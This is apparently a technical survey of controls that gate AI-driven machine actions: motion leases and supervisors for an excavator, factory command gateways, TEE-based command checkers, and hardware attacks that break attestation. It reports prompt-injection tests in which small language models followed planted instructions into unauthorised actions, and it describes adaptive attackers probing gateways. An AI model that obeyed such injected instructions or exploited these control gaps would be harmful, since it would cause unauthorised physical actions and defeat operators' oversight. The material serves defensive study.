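The hash of the path prevents substitutions that ordinary rules would miss. For example, if the contract allows dumping at two places, a path to the second breaks no rule, but its hash differs from the one in a lease for the first.

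The joint positions need a tolerance because a loaded machine never stands perfectly still. In the tests, all 52 delayed starts involved some drift, and a rule that required an exact match would have refused every one. The gateway instead allows each joint to differ from the path's starting point by at most $\rho$:

$$d_k = \min\left(J_k,\ \frac{S_{1k}}{g_{1k}},\ \frac{S_{2k}}{g_{2k}},\ \frac{S_{3k}}{g_{3k}}\right)$$

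$$\rho = \max\left(0,\ \min_k d_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\, v\, \Delta t\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the room for drift at sampled point $k$ on the path. $J_k$ is the angle to the nearest joint limit, and $S_{1k}$, $S_{2k}$ and $S_{3k}$ are the distances of the boom, arm and bucket cylinders from the ends of their strokes. Dividing each distance by its $g$, the change in stroke per unit of joint angle, converts it to an angle. The last term allows for movement between samples, where $v$ is the path's highest sampled joint speed and $\Delta t$ is the longest time between consecutive samples. The formula allows no more drift than there is room for at the tightest point on the path.

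For the excavator, $\rho$ was between 0.096 and 0.115 radians, or about 5.5 to 6.6 degrees. The formula is approximate because it treats the relation between joints and cylinders as linear, and it accounts only for the machine's own limits, not nearby obstacles. In the loaded tests, the largest drift before a start was 0.0033 radians, about 3% of the gateway's tolerance, so these tests provide little evidence about starts with drift near that tolerance.

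The tolerance also covers only the joints. The recorded state includes the position of the excavator's base, but the base stays still in the study. If the tracks slipped after approval, the joint angles could stay the same while the bucket ended up over different ground.

### Checking again at the last moment

When the executor is ready to start, the gateway goes through these steps:

1. It verifies the lease's authentication code and dates, that the lease is unused, and that the gateway still has sole control of the commands to the actuators.
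2. It compares the action, path, recorded state and current mission contract with the hashes in the lease.
3. It checks again that the contract and capability permit the action now.
4. It reads the joint positions and confirms that they are within the tolerance.
5. It marks the lease as used, opens an execution record and releases the path to the executor.

The gateway holds locks on its own records and the record of revocations during all five steps. A revocation therefore takes effect either before the check, in which case the gateway refuses the motion, or after the release. The five steps are atomic, meaning that other programs can't observe or change anything halfway through. The gateway does not repeat the certifier's checks, because the hash shows that the path is the same one the certifier accepted.

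### When permission ends in mid-motion

Atomic dispatch determines whether the motion may start, but the operator may close the dump site a few seconds later, while a full bucket is swinging towards it. A supervisor therefore repeats some of the checks every 10 milliseconds. If the capability has been revoked or has expired, the contract has changed, or a joint has strayed from the path by more than $\rho$, the supervisor closes the execution record and requests a stop. The excavator needs a new lease before it can resume.

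Cutting off a moving machine can cause the harm that the permission was supposed to prevent. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, gives the example of a robot that loses its authority while lifting a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. The robot should return the patient to a supported position before stopping. *CIRRA* (2026) classifies a household robot's skills by whether the robot can halt at any time, only at a safe point, or not at all. The last group includes a two-armed robot's skill of putting a ball into a can it is holding, because letting go would drop the ball or the can. *RegenHarness* (2026), a control program for robots, also uses leases and warns that a lease is "not a physical emergency stop".

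For the excavator, Heydari Shahna and colleagues compute a stopping path in which each joint follows a polynomial:

$$u_S(\tau) = c_0 + c_1\tau + c_2\tau^2 + c_3\tau^3 + c_4\tau^4 + c_5\tau^5$$

The six coefficients are chosen so that the stop begins with the position, speed and acceleration that the original path had at that moment, and ends at a chosen position with zero speed and zero acceleration. The software first picks the end position that gives the smoothest stop, then curls the bucket back if it would otherwise tip out its load. It tries durations from 0.5 to 8 seconds in steps of 0.05 seconds and uses the first that passes checks at 41 points along the path.

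If the operator revokes permission at time $t_r$, the stopping path takes over no later than

$$t_r + \Delta_m + \delta_s$$

where $\Delta_m$ is the supervision interval and $\delta_s$ is the longest time needed to compute and install the stop. Heydari Shahna and colleagues prove this bound, but it applies only if the search finds an acceptable stop. It also limits when braking begins, not when the machine comes to rest. The planned stops swung the excavator through as much as 33 degrees, which would matter to anyone standing nearby.

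### One dump order

The simulated tests included an order whose site closed 2.8 seconds after the motion began:

1. The excavator has a full bucket. The contract permits dumping at the site, so the gateway approves the dump and issues a lease.
2. About a second later, the executor asks to start. The site is still open and the joints have barely moved, so the gateway uses up the lease and releases the path.
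3. After 2.8 seconds the operator closes the site. The path is still mechanically sound, and the excavator has not yet reached the dumping phase, which begins 11.3 seconds after the start.
4. The next supervision check detects the closure. The simulator pauses while the software computes a stop, and the excavator then brakes and holds its load.
5. The operator reopens the site 26 seconds after the original start. The generator produces a new path from where the machine now stands, the gateway issues a new lease, and the excavator dumps the soil.

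With a gateway that performed the same checks at the start but had no supervisor, the excavator dumped up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil into the closed site.

The lease matters if the operator closes the site earlier. In another set of tests, the operator closed the site half a second after approval, before the executor had requested a start. The full gateway blocked the start, and the excavator kept its load until the site reopened. A gateway that made its full checks only at approval accepted the lease as authentic, unexpired and unused, so the excavator dumped its whole load into the closed site.

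### Attacks on the gateway

To test the gateway without simulating the digging, the researchers generated 552 attacks from 23 families and 120 legitimate requests from five. They compared the full method with simpler gateways:

| Checks | Unauthorised starts |
|---|---|
| None | 504 |
| Physical limits only | 504 |
| Mission limits only | 240 |
| Mission and physical limits, at approval and again at the start | 240 |
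| Full checks at approval; only authenticity, expiry and single use at the start | 120 |
| Full method | 0 |

The other 48 attacks could not cause an unauthorised start under any gateway. Half tried to write directly to the actuators, which the test setup blocked by assumption. The other half targeted a place that was physically hazardous but that the operator had authorised.

The 120 failures in the fifth row resulted from the time gap, because that gateway made every check but made most of them too early. The full method also accepted all 120 legitimate requests. A version that required the machine to be exactly unchanged stopped every attack too, but refused 24 legitimate requests because the bucket had drifted by 4 millimetres.

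The researchers also wrote automated attackers that observed each decision and its reason, then adjusted the next attempt. These attackers never succeeded against the full method in 5,120 queries. They succeeded in every campaign against all the other gateways except the one that demanded an exact match. But the attackers varied templates from the researchers' own attack families, so a kind of attack the researchers hadn't thought of might still work.

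Stopping prompt injection alone did not require a lease. The researchers gave two small Qwen language models 30 prompts with planted instructions under each of two system prompts. Without a gateway, the models' commands produced 29 or 30 unauthorised actions in each set. Mission limits combined with physical checks stopped them all, as did the full method. The lease and the supervisor help against changes that happen after approval, which a better language model would not prevent.

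### How much soil fell

In each of four digging conditions, tests with a loaded bucket closed the site at ten different times after the start. The table gives the worst result for each response. The last three columns cover closures that happened while the excavator was still swinging towards the site.

| Response to closure | Soil in closed site, closure before dumping (m³) | Soil in closed site, closure during dumping (m³) | Time to settle (s) | Back-swing | Peak swing torque, share of nominal limit |
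|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after the start | 1.23 | 1.23 | – | – | – |
| Freeze the target position | 0.00 | 0.24 | 6.3 | 24.9° | 102% |
| Checked stop with bucket curl | 0.00 | 0.33 | 2.1 | 0.05° | 74% |

Freezing spilled slightly less soil than the checked stop, but it overloaded the swing motor for up to 3.2 seconds and made the excavator swing back by almost 25 degrees. The checked stop brought the machine to rest much more gently. A version without the bucket curl let 0.51 cubic metres of soil fall into the closed site.

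No response could keep the site completely clear once dumping had begun. When the excavator froze, at most 0.02 cubic metres of soil left the bucket during the stop, so most of the 0.24 cubic metres must already have been in the air. Revoking approval can't bring back soil that has left the bucket or a payment that has left the bank.

These results come from a simulator that paused the excavator while the software computed each stop, which took a median of 142 milliseconds. A real excavator would keep moving during that time, which is longer than 14 supervision intervals, so the software would have to predict the position from which the stop would start. The paper assumes a limit on this delay but does not establish one. The prototype was written in Python, so faster code might shorten the delay. The model of the excavator's joints and cylinders relies on *RoboCompiler* (2026), which leaves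 transfer to hardware for future work.

### Which component should check last

The excavator's gateway can lock the record of revocations while it checks. In a factory, the facts behind a decision are often spread over several computers, and the component that checks them may have only a copy.

D'Agati and colleagues emulated a controller that ran a control cycle every 10 milliseconds and held the official record of whether an assembly line was running. A separate gateway checked a copy of that record before sending a command to restart the conveyor. When an operator paused the line just after someone had submitted the command, 567 of 1,100 commands still took effect on the paused line. That share depends on how the researchers timed the pauses, so the range of delays in which the check often failed is more informative. The check missed at least half of the pauses that came 6 to 16 milliseconds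 after submission.

None of the 1,100 commands took effect on a paused line when the controller itself made the last check, in the same cycle as it acted. D'Agati and colleagues point out that this follows from the design. A controller that consults its own record can't act on an outdated copy.

A check of the current state can still miss a change that has since been reversed. If an operator pauses the line to clear a jam and then resumes it, carrying out a restart command issued before the pause may be wrong. A controller that checked only whether the line was running executed 285 of 1,000 such commands, while one that also compared a version number, which goes up with every change, executed none. *NavGPT-3* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot's permission to move, so that a command from before a pause stays invalid after it.

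The version number has to cover the right facts. When it increased with every change in the controller's data, between 37% and 100% of valid commands failed to run, depending on how quickly the data changed. When it covered only the state of the line, the controller refused no valid commands.

A gateway that blocks commands in uncertain cases could block a command to stop a machine, so D'Agati and colleagues exempt ordinary stop commands from these checks. They also make each stop command cancel earlier commands that are still waiting for the same machine. Without this cancellation, the gateway released 238 of 330 restart commands after the stop, compared with none when cancellation was used. Emergency stops use separate safety equipment and never pass through the gateway.

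These experiments used software controllers without physical inputs or outputs. They show where a check has to run, but not what would happen to a conveyor or its operator.

### What the excavator design takes on trust

Heydari Shahna and colleagues used no TEE. Their proof assumes the gateway, motion generator, certifier, executor, contract store, sensors and clock are trustworthy. It also assumes an exclusive command sink, meaning commands can reach the actuators only through the gateway. Without this assumption, an attacker could ignore the lease and write to the hydraulic valves.

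Published work on exclusive device access addresses the command sink most directly. Sancus and TeeM3 can prevent other software on a chip from reaching a device's registers. *CyFence* (2025), which uses a TEE to protect industrial controllers, relies on TrustZone to block software outside the secure world in the same way. None of these designs prevents someone from pulling a manual lever or connecting another controller to the valves. Scopelliti and colleagues also note that a device may produce an output of its own when a driver takes control after a reset. Such an output might only make an LED flicker, but it might also move a hydraulic valve. They leave the problem to the individual driver.

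Protected input drivers and designs such as SensorGuard-RV address part of the assumption about sensors. They can stop the host from forging a joint angle on its way to the processor, but they cannot correct a faulty or badly mounted sensor. Readings must also be recent, because the tolerance check and the supervisor both depend on the machine's current position, but SensorGuard-RV sets no limit on their age.

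A TEE could isolate the gateway, and attestation could identify its code. The generator and the certifier would also need isolation and attestation, since the gateway accepts their work. Attestation would not reveal a mistake in the tolerance formula or in the model of the excavator.

The gateway needs a trustworthy clock to enforce expiry times, but device isolation does not generally provide one. For SGX, *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) has a group of enclaves compare their clocks with one another and with a remote time server. The protocol tolerates attackers who control the operating systems of fewer than half the machines. Confidential virtual machines have better protection built in. Intel TDX detects when the hypervisor has shifted the processor's time counter, and AMD SEV-SNP can give each virtual machine a counter that the hypervisor can't alter.

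Besides a correct clock, the supervisor needs to run every 10 milliseconds and to receive any revocation. Most of the device-isolation designs let the host suspend protected code or hold back its messages. If the host held back only the revocation, the supervisor would still stop the excavator once the capability expired. If the host suspended the supervisor but not the executor, the excavator would finish the dump, because the executor already has the whole path.

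## Command checks, deadlines and proof of execution in embedded controllers

The last computer before a motor or valve is usually a small embedded controller running a control loop. At fixed intervals, the loop reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target and sends the motor or valve a new command. One approved action may take hundreds of these commands, and an attacker who takes over the controller's software can change any of them.

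Several designs put a final check in TrustZone's secure world, on the same chip as the controller. The check has to finish before the next command is due.

### Physical rules for a rover

*Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (Hasan and Mohan, 2019) presents a checker called Contego-TEE. In its threat model, the attacker has administrator access to Linux on the device and can add a malicious program, alter the control software or flood a motor with commands, but cannot touch the hardware. Linux normally does not check whether a command makes physical sense, so any program with access to the motor's connection can send any value.

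Contego-TEE intercepts each command in the Linux kernel and passes it to a checker in the secure world, which applies three rules:

- Permission: A table lists which programs may use which actuators.
- State: The command must fit the current sensor readings. For example, a water tank's alarm may sound only if the level is too high or the temperature is out of range.
- Rate: A program may send only a set number of commands in each period.

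If a command breaks a rule, the checker can ignore it, which leaves the actuator following its last accepted command. That may be fine for a syringe pump, but a drone could crash if it went too long without new commands. The checker can instead send a safe command.

Hasan tested Contego-TEE on a small line-following rover controlled by a Raspberry Pi 3. The rules required the rover to go forward while it was on the line and to turn back when it drifted off. Malicious code planted in the control software switched off one of the motors. The rover stayed on course when the checker was running but stopped following the line when it was not. The checker also blocked a burst of commands to speed up. The rules worked against these two attacks, which they were suited to, but the tests do not give a general detection rate.

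The checker added about 20 milliseconds to a control task on average, and 43 in the worst of 10,000 trials. Hasan concluded that this setup suits loops that run at most 15 times a second.

The design relies on Linux to send each command to the checker, which is a weakness. An attacker who modified the kernel could presumably skip that step and write to the motor directly, unless TrustZone also reserved the motor's interface for the secure world.

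### Checking a random selection

In *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, Hasan and Mohan (2023) describe a rover whose controller sends four commands every 200 milliseconds to set the speed and direction of its motors. They found that checking all four made the task take 261 milliseconds, so it missed its deadline. Most of the delay came from switching between Linux and the secure world, which took about 66 milliseconds each time.

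Their system, SCATE, saves time by checking only some of the commands in each cycle. If it always checked the same ones, an attacker could simply forge the others, so SCATE varies its selection at random. It sets the odds using game theory. The designer chooses a set of commands $C$ to check, and the attacker chooses a set $A$ to forge. If the two sets partly overlap, the designer's reward is

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} w_i}{\sum_{i \in C \cup A} w_i}$$

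where $w_i$ is the importance that the designer gives to command $i$. The reward is much higher if the sets match exactly and strongly negative if they do not overlap at all. An optimisation program then calculates how often to use each selection, assuming that the attacker responds in the most damaging way.

In one example, the controller sends three commands and has time to check two. SCATE checks the first and second commands in 25% of cycles, the second and third in another 25%, and the first and third in the remaining 50%. Each command therefore has at least a 50% chance of being checked.

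Hasan and Mohan tested the method on four devices, with one simulated attack on each:

| Device | Deadline | Commands checked | Average detection delay | 99% of attacks detected within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 200 ms | 2 of 4 | 1 cycle | 3 cycles (0.6 s) |
| Drone flight controller | 200 ms | 2 of 5 | 2 cycles | 8 cycles (1.6 s) |
| Robotic arm | 250 ms | 2 of 4 | 3 cycles | 12 cycles (3 s) |
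| Syringe pump | 300 ms | 3 of 7 | 2 cycles | 8 cycles (2.4 s) |

Checking every command missed the deadline on all four devices, while SCATE met it. SCATE used 30% to 47% less processor time than checking every command, but 1.5 to 3.2 times as much as running with no checks.

Commands that SCATE does not select for checking go straight to the actuator, so an attacker can keep sending forged commands until one gets through. Hasan and Mohan argue that physical inertia gives the checker time to respond, because a drone does not fall the instant its propellers stop. This argument is reasonable for attacks that need several cycles to cause harm. It is less convincing for the syringe pump, where the simulated attack delivered too much fluid, because a later check cannot remove a drug that has already entered the patient's body.

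SCATE also appears to make the random selection outside the secure world, since it enters the secure world only for commands it has already selected. An attacker who controlled the selection code might be able to predict or change the selection. Hasan and Mohan suggest sending several commands to the secure world in one batch to reduce the number of slow switches, but they leave this to future work.

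### Checking how a brake responds

*CyFence* monitors whether the machine behaves as it should, instead of judging each command separately. It assumes that an attacker can change the controller's settings, its target or its output, but that sensor data arriving over the vehicle's network is genuine. The secure world receives the sensor data first and keeps its own copy of the correct settings. The ordinary controller then does its work in the normal world, and the secure world compares the result with these bounds:

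$$\text{bounds}(t) = \text{target} \pm e^{-\omega_n \xi t}$$

Here $t$ is time, $\omega_n$ describes how fast the control loop reacts, and $\xi$ describes how quickly its oscillations die away. A healthy loop settles towards its target, so the permitted range narrows over time. If the machine leaves this range, or the controller fails to produce an output on time, the secure world starts a recovery procedure, such as switching to a simpler backup controller that attackers cannot reach over the network.

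The researchers simulated a car's anti-lock brakes, which control how much the wheels skid. Slip, the measure of skidding, is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked one. The normal slip target was 0.12. The table shows how far the car travelled while slowing from 126 to 18 km/h after an attacker changed the target.

| Target slip | Distance without CyFence | Distance with CyFence | Time to detection |
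|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (normal) | 62.87 m | 62.87 m | – |
| 0.1 | 63.63 m | 63.56 m | 0.88 s |
| 0.5 | 71.87 m | 64.20 m | 0.29 s |
| 0.9 | 90.68 m | 63.87 m | 0.18 s |

CyFence detected the most dangerous change soonest and prevented nearly all of the extra braking distance. It took much longer to detect the mildest change, and by then the car had covered most of the extra 76 centimetres. The researchers argue that an attack does little harm while the brakes stay within the bounds. But their formula ignores uncertainty about how the vehicle will behave, so a real car might need wider bounds to avoid false alarms. Wider bounds would also let stronger attacks go unnoticed.

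The check took 502 microseconds of a 5-millisecond control cycle, or 27 microseconds when the software looked up the bounds in a table. Entering and leaving the secure world took 12 microseconds of this. The researchers measured these times on a microcontroller without Linux, which explains much of the difference from SCATE's 66 milliseconds. On such a chip, a controller may have time to check every command, so the case for random selection depends heavily on the platform.

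### When the host withholds a command

A host that cannot forge commands may still delay or drop them, or keep the protected program from running. This can be just as dangerous, because many actuators keep following their last command until a new one arrives, so a motor may keep turning or a valve may stay open.

Encryption does not stop the host from delaying a controller. *On Securing Cloud-Hosted Cyber-Physical Systems Using Trusted Execution Environments* (Naseri, Lucia and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller for a simulated system of four water tanks that runs in an SGX enclave. Each cycle took 905 microseconds, compared with 479 without SGX, well within the 100 milliseconds between readings. The design protects messages against forgery and replay, but the host still decides when the enclave runs, and a one-second pause would make the pumps miss ten updates.

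The host can also cause delays that are harder to notice. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it can be slow to provide a memory page, or hold back the result of a file or network request while the enclave waits.

To prevent this, protected software needs guaranteed processor time. The usual method uses a timer that the host cannot disable. At set times, the timer interrupts whatever is running and transfers control to a trusted scheduler, which decides what runs next.

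Aion, the design by Alder and colleagues, brings this method to small processors like Sancus. It links interrupts from timers and devices to enclaves, so that an enclave can respond even if an attacker controls all the other software. The scheduler runs in its own enclave. The hardware also limits how long any program can block interrupts, so that a hostile program can't keep the processor indefinitely by blocking them. Aion can guarantee deadlines only for a limited number of enclaves, because they share processor time.

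*RT-TEE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) does something similar with TrustZone, reserving timers for the secure world so that a small trusted scheduler can interrupt untrusted code whenever a critical task is due. The task also needs access to its sensor or motor, so RT-TEE's monitor limits how long other programs may use a device.

Small trusted operating systems usually lack features such as networking and file storage, so a protected controller may still need Linux. Ringmaster lets an enclave request these services from Linux through a shared queue and keep working while it waits for the answer. A trusted operating system in the secure world schedules both the enclaves and Linux, and enclaves reach time-critical devices through drivers that Linux does not control.

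Habeeb and colleagues define the timing goal with an example in which an enclave must send a valid message to a device within a time $T$ and needs at most $T/2$ to check and send one. If Linux supplies a valid message before $T/2$, the enclave must send that message. Otherwise it can send a backup. Linux can therefore force the enclave to use the backup but cannot delay the message past $T$. On the drone the researchers built, the enclave keeps stabilising the aircraft if Linux withholds the operator's instructions.

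Ringmaster reduced data throughput by 0% to 3% compared with ordinary programs. Its guarantee doesn't cover interference through shared hardware, so a hostile program might still slow the enclave by heavily using the memory or cache. The approach seems to be rare outside research. Habeeb and colleagues found that deployed equipment mostly uses TEEs for cryptography and for verifying software at startup, and seldom for keeping critical programs running.

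### A late command in a 20-millisecond loop

Security software can make a controller late. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2026) studies microcontrollers that run a real-time operating system in TrustZone's normal world. Such a system starts each task at a set time and keeps time by counting regular interrupts called ticks.

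Some services in the secure world have to block these interrupts. During attestation, for example, malware could otherwise interrupt the measurement and move to a part of memory that the service had already checked. But the hardware can remember only one tick while interrupts are blocked. The number of ticks lost is

$$\text{lost} = \max\left(0,\ \left\lfloor \frac{\phi + A}{T} \right\rfloor - 1\right)$$

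where $A$ is how long the service runs, $T$ is the time between ticks, and $\phi$ is the time since the last tick when the service starts. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With ticks every 0.1 milliseconds, measuring 256 kilobytes of memory put the clock 202 to 238 milliseconds behind, depending on the operating system. Installing a 128-kilobyte update put it about 2.9 seconds behind.

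In one test, a controller had to adjust a motor's position every 20 milliseconds:

1. The controller set the motor's voltage about 2.2 seconds into the test. Its next command was due at 2.2199 seconds.
2. At 2.2003 seconds, a secure service started and blocked the ticks for 19 milliseconds.
3. The service finished just before the next command was due. But the operating system's clock was now slow, so it left the controller asleep.
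4. The controller woke at 2.2389 seconds, 19 milliseconds late.

The motor ran for about 39 milliseconds on a voltage meant to last 20, and its position was off by up to 3.2 degrees. That error would be almost 6 centimetres at the end of a one-metre robot arm, enough to hit a nearby object or person. No attacker forged or altered a command in this test, so checking where the commands came from would not have revealed a problem. The operating system also reported no error.

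Short interruptions add up too. In another test, a service blocked two ticks every 10 milliseconds, and the operating system lost one of them each time. After ten seconds, the controller would be 100 milliseconds behind, or five full cycles.

Joia Neto and colleagues fixed the clock by having the secure world count the ticks during each service. Before returning control, it updates the clock and marks any overdue tasks as ready to run. This took 118 lines of code for one operating system and 280 for another. With this change, the motor tests gave the same results as tests with no interruptions.

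But correcting the clock doesn't make up for commands the controller has already missed. The service in the motor test happened to finish just before the deadline, but a 20-millisecond loop would miss about 145 commands during a 2.9-second update. Joia Neto and colleagues treat this as a separate scheduling problem. An attacker might also be able to cause such delays by repeatedly requesting secure services.

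### Evidence that code ran

After an action, the owner may want evidence that the controller carried out its instructions. Ordinary attestation can identify the code on the device but does not show that the code ran. Proof of execution adds evidence that a particular function ran after the owner's request and produced a particular output.

APEX, which *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) presented under the name VAPE, provides this on simple microcontrollers. It adds a small hardware circuit that controls a one-bit flag called EXEC, which no software can change. A proof works as follows:

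1. The owner's computer sends the device a challenge, as in ordinary attestation.
2. The device runs the function, and the hardware sets EXEC to 1 only if the function runs properly from start to finish.
3. Trusted code in read-only memory uses a secret key to compute an authentication code that covers the challenge, the function's code, its output and the flag.
4. The owner's computer checks the authentication code against the expected function and a flag of 1. If they match, it accepts the output.

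The hardware resets the flag to 0 if an interrupt occurs while the function is running, or if other software or a device with direct memory access changes the function's data during the run. According to *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024), the code and output must also stay unchanged until the device has measured them.

Researchers formally verified the APEX hardware, but it relies on VRASED, the attestation design that Bognar and colleagues later attacked. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) also points out that APEX does not stop attacks that exploit a bug in the function to change the order in which its instructions run. The code would still match its measurement, so the proof of execution could be valid even though the function had misbehaved.

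The ban on interrupts is a more practical problem for a machine, because an emergency-stop button may signal through an interrupt, and handling it would invalidate the proof. *ASAP* (2022) allows the function to have its own interrupts. It keeps their handler code in protected memory and measures that code along with the table that links each interrupt to its handler. ASAP needs less extra hardware than APEX and adds no running time. But an interrupt that belongs to any other program still invalidates the proof, so ASAP does not suit a real-time operating system that regularly switches between tasks.

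### Proof alongside other tasks

*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) introduces PEARTS, a system that removes this restriction. It runs on an ordinary microcontroller with TrustZone and does not require changes to the operating system.

When a request arrives, code in the secure world measures the function and starts it in the normal world. The operating system can pause the function to run other tasks. During each pause, TrustZone protects the function's memory and the devices it is using. If another task tries to access them, PEARTS records the attempt but allows it, because blocking it might stop something critical. A separate secure timer records the length of each pause.

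When the function finishes, the secure world signs the result:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(F) \parallel c \parallel E \parallel L \parallel o\big)$$

$H(F)$ is the hash of the function, $c$ is the owner's challenge, $E$ lists any interference, $L$ records the pauses, and $o$ is the output. The secret key $sk$ never leaves the secure world.

The owner's computer should reject the output if the signature is wrong, if the log shows interference, or if a pause was too long for the task. If a function requests a 10-second sleep but the operating system wakes it after 15 seconds, the device still signs the report, and the log records the delay. PEARTS therefore lets the owner detect delays but does not prevent them. A compromised operating system could also keep the function from finishing at all.

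Eight test programs, including ones for a syringe pump, a temperature sensor and a Geiger counter, took 10.6% to 19.8% longer to run with PEARTS when no other tasks were competing for the processor, and up to 26.8% longer when eight other tasks were running. Preparing for a proof took about 0.08 milliseconds, and producing the report took up to 0.14 milliseconds. The trusted code is 569 lines long, including the cryptography.

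PEARTS records every pause, so a long-running function can produce a large log. It is therefore better suited to a single action than to an endless control loop. Joia Neto and colleagues suggest sending the log in parts, or having the device check the pauses itself and report only whether they were acceptable.

### Whether the valve moved

Suppose the farm's owner asks for proof that the controller ran its "close valve" function. A valid report can show that the right code ran, that nothing interfered with it, and that its output was "closed". Together with the agent's decision log, it could link the approval to the code that issued the command. But the report would look the same if the valve had jammed or lost power.

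Proof of execution can also cover sensor readings, from the moment the device converts a measurement into digital data. A proven reading from a flow meter would be better evidence that the water had stopped than a proof from the valve's controller. The owner would still have to trust that the meter works properly and measures the right pipe.

A command may have run even if its proof is missing or invalid. The host could let the function run and then discard the report, or an interrupt could invalidate an APEX proof after the motor had moved. Repeating a command to close a tap would do no harm. But if a syringe pump had delivered a dose and its proof went missing, repeating the command could give the patient a second dose.

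## Compromised hosts, side channels and misdirected attestation

A report that a controller ran its "close valve" function is only as trustworthy as the hardware that signed it. Attestation, decision logs and motion leases all depend on secret keys and unaltered code. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several ways to steal the keys, alter the code or falsify the evidence about it.

The attacks differ in the access they need, from carrying a machine's network traffic to handling its memory modules, and in the guarantees they break. A TEE may fail to keep data secret, unaltered (integrity) or current (freshness), or fail to report accurately what it is running (attestation). In equipment that moves, a loss of secrecy can quickly lead to a loss of integrity, because the leaked secret may be the key that authenticates commands.

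### What the host learns from timing

An attacker who only relays encrypted messages can still learn a lot from their timing. In the flood detector of Scopelliti and colleagues, field modules contact the tap module only to report a flood. If the attacker sees one message from each field module and then one from the tap module to the driver, they can infer that both fields are flooded and the tap is closing.

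The host needs no flaw in the TEE to do this, and the knowledge makes its ability to withhold messages more dangerous. An operator would soon notice if the host dropped messages at random, but a host that can identify the one message that matters can drop only that one. For example, a message from the operator to the excavator's gateway on an otherwise quiet connection is probably a revocation. A control loop that sends a command every 20 milliseconds reveals less, because it sends messages whether or not anything has changed.

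Timing and other indirect signs can also expose what happens inside the processor. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026), a bulletin about a study of leaks from confidential virtual machines, points to two features of the company's Zen 5 processors that limit what the host can learn from encrypted memory and from performance counters. It leaves the rest to software developers and advises them to use constant-time algorithms, which take equally long whatever the secret is, and to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Programmers can write encryption this way, but they can't so easily hide the timing of a controller that must act when the soil gets wet.

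PowerHooK, a software attack on AMD's protected virtual machines, recovers bytes of an encryption key from power readings that the processor exposes to software. AMD replied that the researchers had found another way to exploit known vulnerabilities. It added that SEV-ES, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, was never meant to withstand a fully malicious hypervisor. For SEV-SNP, it pointed to a supported configuration as the mitigation.

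### Control of the hypervisor

SEV-SNP is supposed to protect a virtual machine even from an attacker who controls the hypervisor, such as a dishonest employee of the cloud company or an intruder who has taken over its software. Skyfall, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, breaks the secrecy part of this protection. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that, in a test, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key and the contents of a virtual machine's registers, which hold the values a processor is working on.

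The key was easier to get in the test than it would be in practice, because the researchers had changed the virtual machine's kernel to pause while the key was exposed. They say a real attacker could use an existing technique instead. According to *SKYFALL*, the researchers' own summary, the attack also exposes AMD's decrypted microcode patches (updates to the processor's internal instructions) and memory the processor reserves for low-level firmware. AMD lists a microcode fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in November.

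Skyfall only reads data, but a policy engine in such a virtual machine may hold the keys that authenticate approved commands. If one of those keys leaked, the attacker could send commands without the policy engine's approval, and the driver module would accept them as authentic.

StackWarp breaks integrity more directly, by letting an attacker on the host change how a program in a SEV-SNP virtual machine runs. CISPA, the German research centre where the researchers work, says the attack bypasses core security mechanisms without access to the unencrypted data. The researchers used it to get past password checks and run their own code in the virtual machine's kernel, according to The Hacker News (2026). They also recovered a private key from a single faulty signature.

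A launch measurement does not detect this, so a policy engine could pass attestation and later skip a check. AMD released microcode updates for StackWarp in July and October 2025.

A malicious hypervisor can also attack freshness. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* concerns Staleus, an attack in which the chip's security processor may read old data from memory and lose the virtual machine's recent changes. If a lost change recorded that a gateway had used up a lease, the gateway might accept the same lease again.

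### Forged reports from genuine chips

Mior, an attack made public in November 2026, breaks secrecy, integrity and attestation. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. The attack also requires a PCIe device such as a graphics card, which servers that run AI models usually have. XCA's *Mior* (2026), a summary by the ETH Zurich researchers who found the flaw, describes the attack as software-only.

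The flaw concerns the table where an AMD processor records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. Mior leaves part of that table unprotected when the server starts, which lets the attacker read and change the memory of a confidential virtual machine. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 of the researchers' attempts. It also worked with ciphertext hiding switched on, one of the two Zen 5 features that AMD recommends for defending against side channels.

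In another test, the researchers made a malicious virtual machine produce attestation reports that described a harmless one. A genuine AMD chip signed these reports, so the signature, certificates and nonce were valid. Only the measurement was false, and the attacker had chosen it to match the verifier's reference value.

A forged report is especially harmful in designs that hand out keys after attestation, such as authentic execution. On a vulnerable AMD server, such a scheme would give the tap's key to the attacker's program. Omega would lose both its outer protection and the planned barriers between its agents and its policy engine, because both rely on the same table of memory permissions.

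The researchers tested one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors potentially affected but had no such machine whose BIOS they could change. Mior requires an attacker who can rewrite the server's BIOS. Such an attacker can already compromise ordinary virtual machines, but AMD tells SEV-SNP customers that they need not trust the BIOS, so SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against Mior.

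Two earlier attacks corrupted the same table as Mior while the server was starting. RMPocalypse became public in October 2025, and *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes a software attack that gave access to a victim's memory and forged attestation reports. Mior exploits a separate flaw that AMD's fix for Fabricked does not remove. Finding three flaws in one startup process in little more than a year suggests that more may follow.

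### Getting a fix to the machine and to the verifier

AMD's embedded processors, which it sells for equipment other than ordinary servers, tend to get their fixes later:

| Flaw | Fix for server processors | Fix for embedded processors |
|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | July and October 2025 | Scheduled for April 2026 (8004 and 9004 series) |
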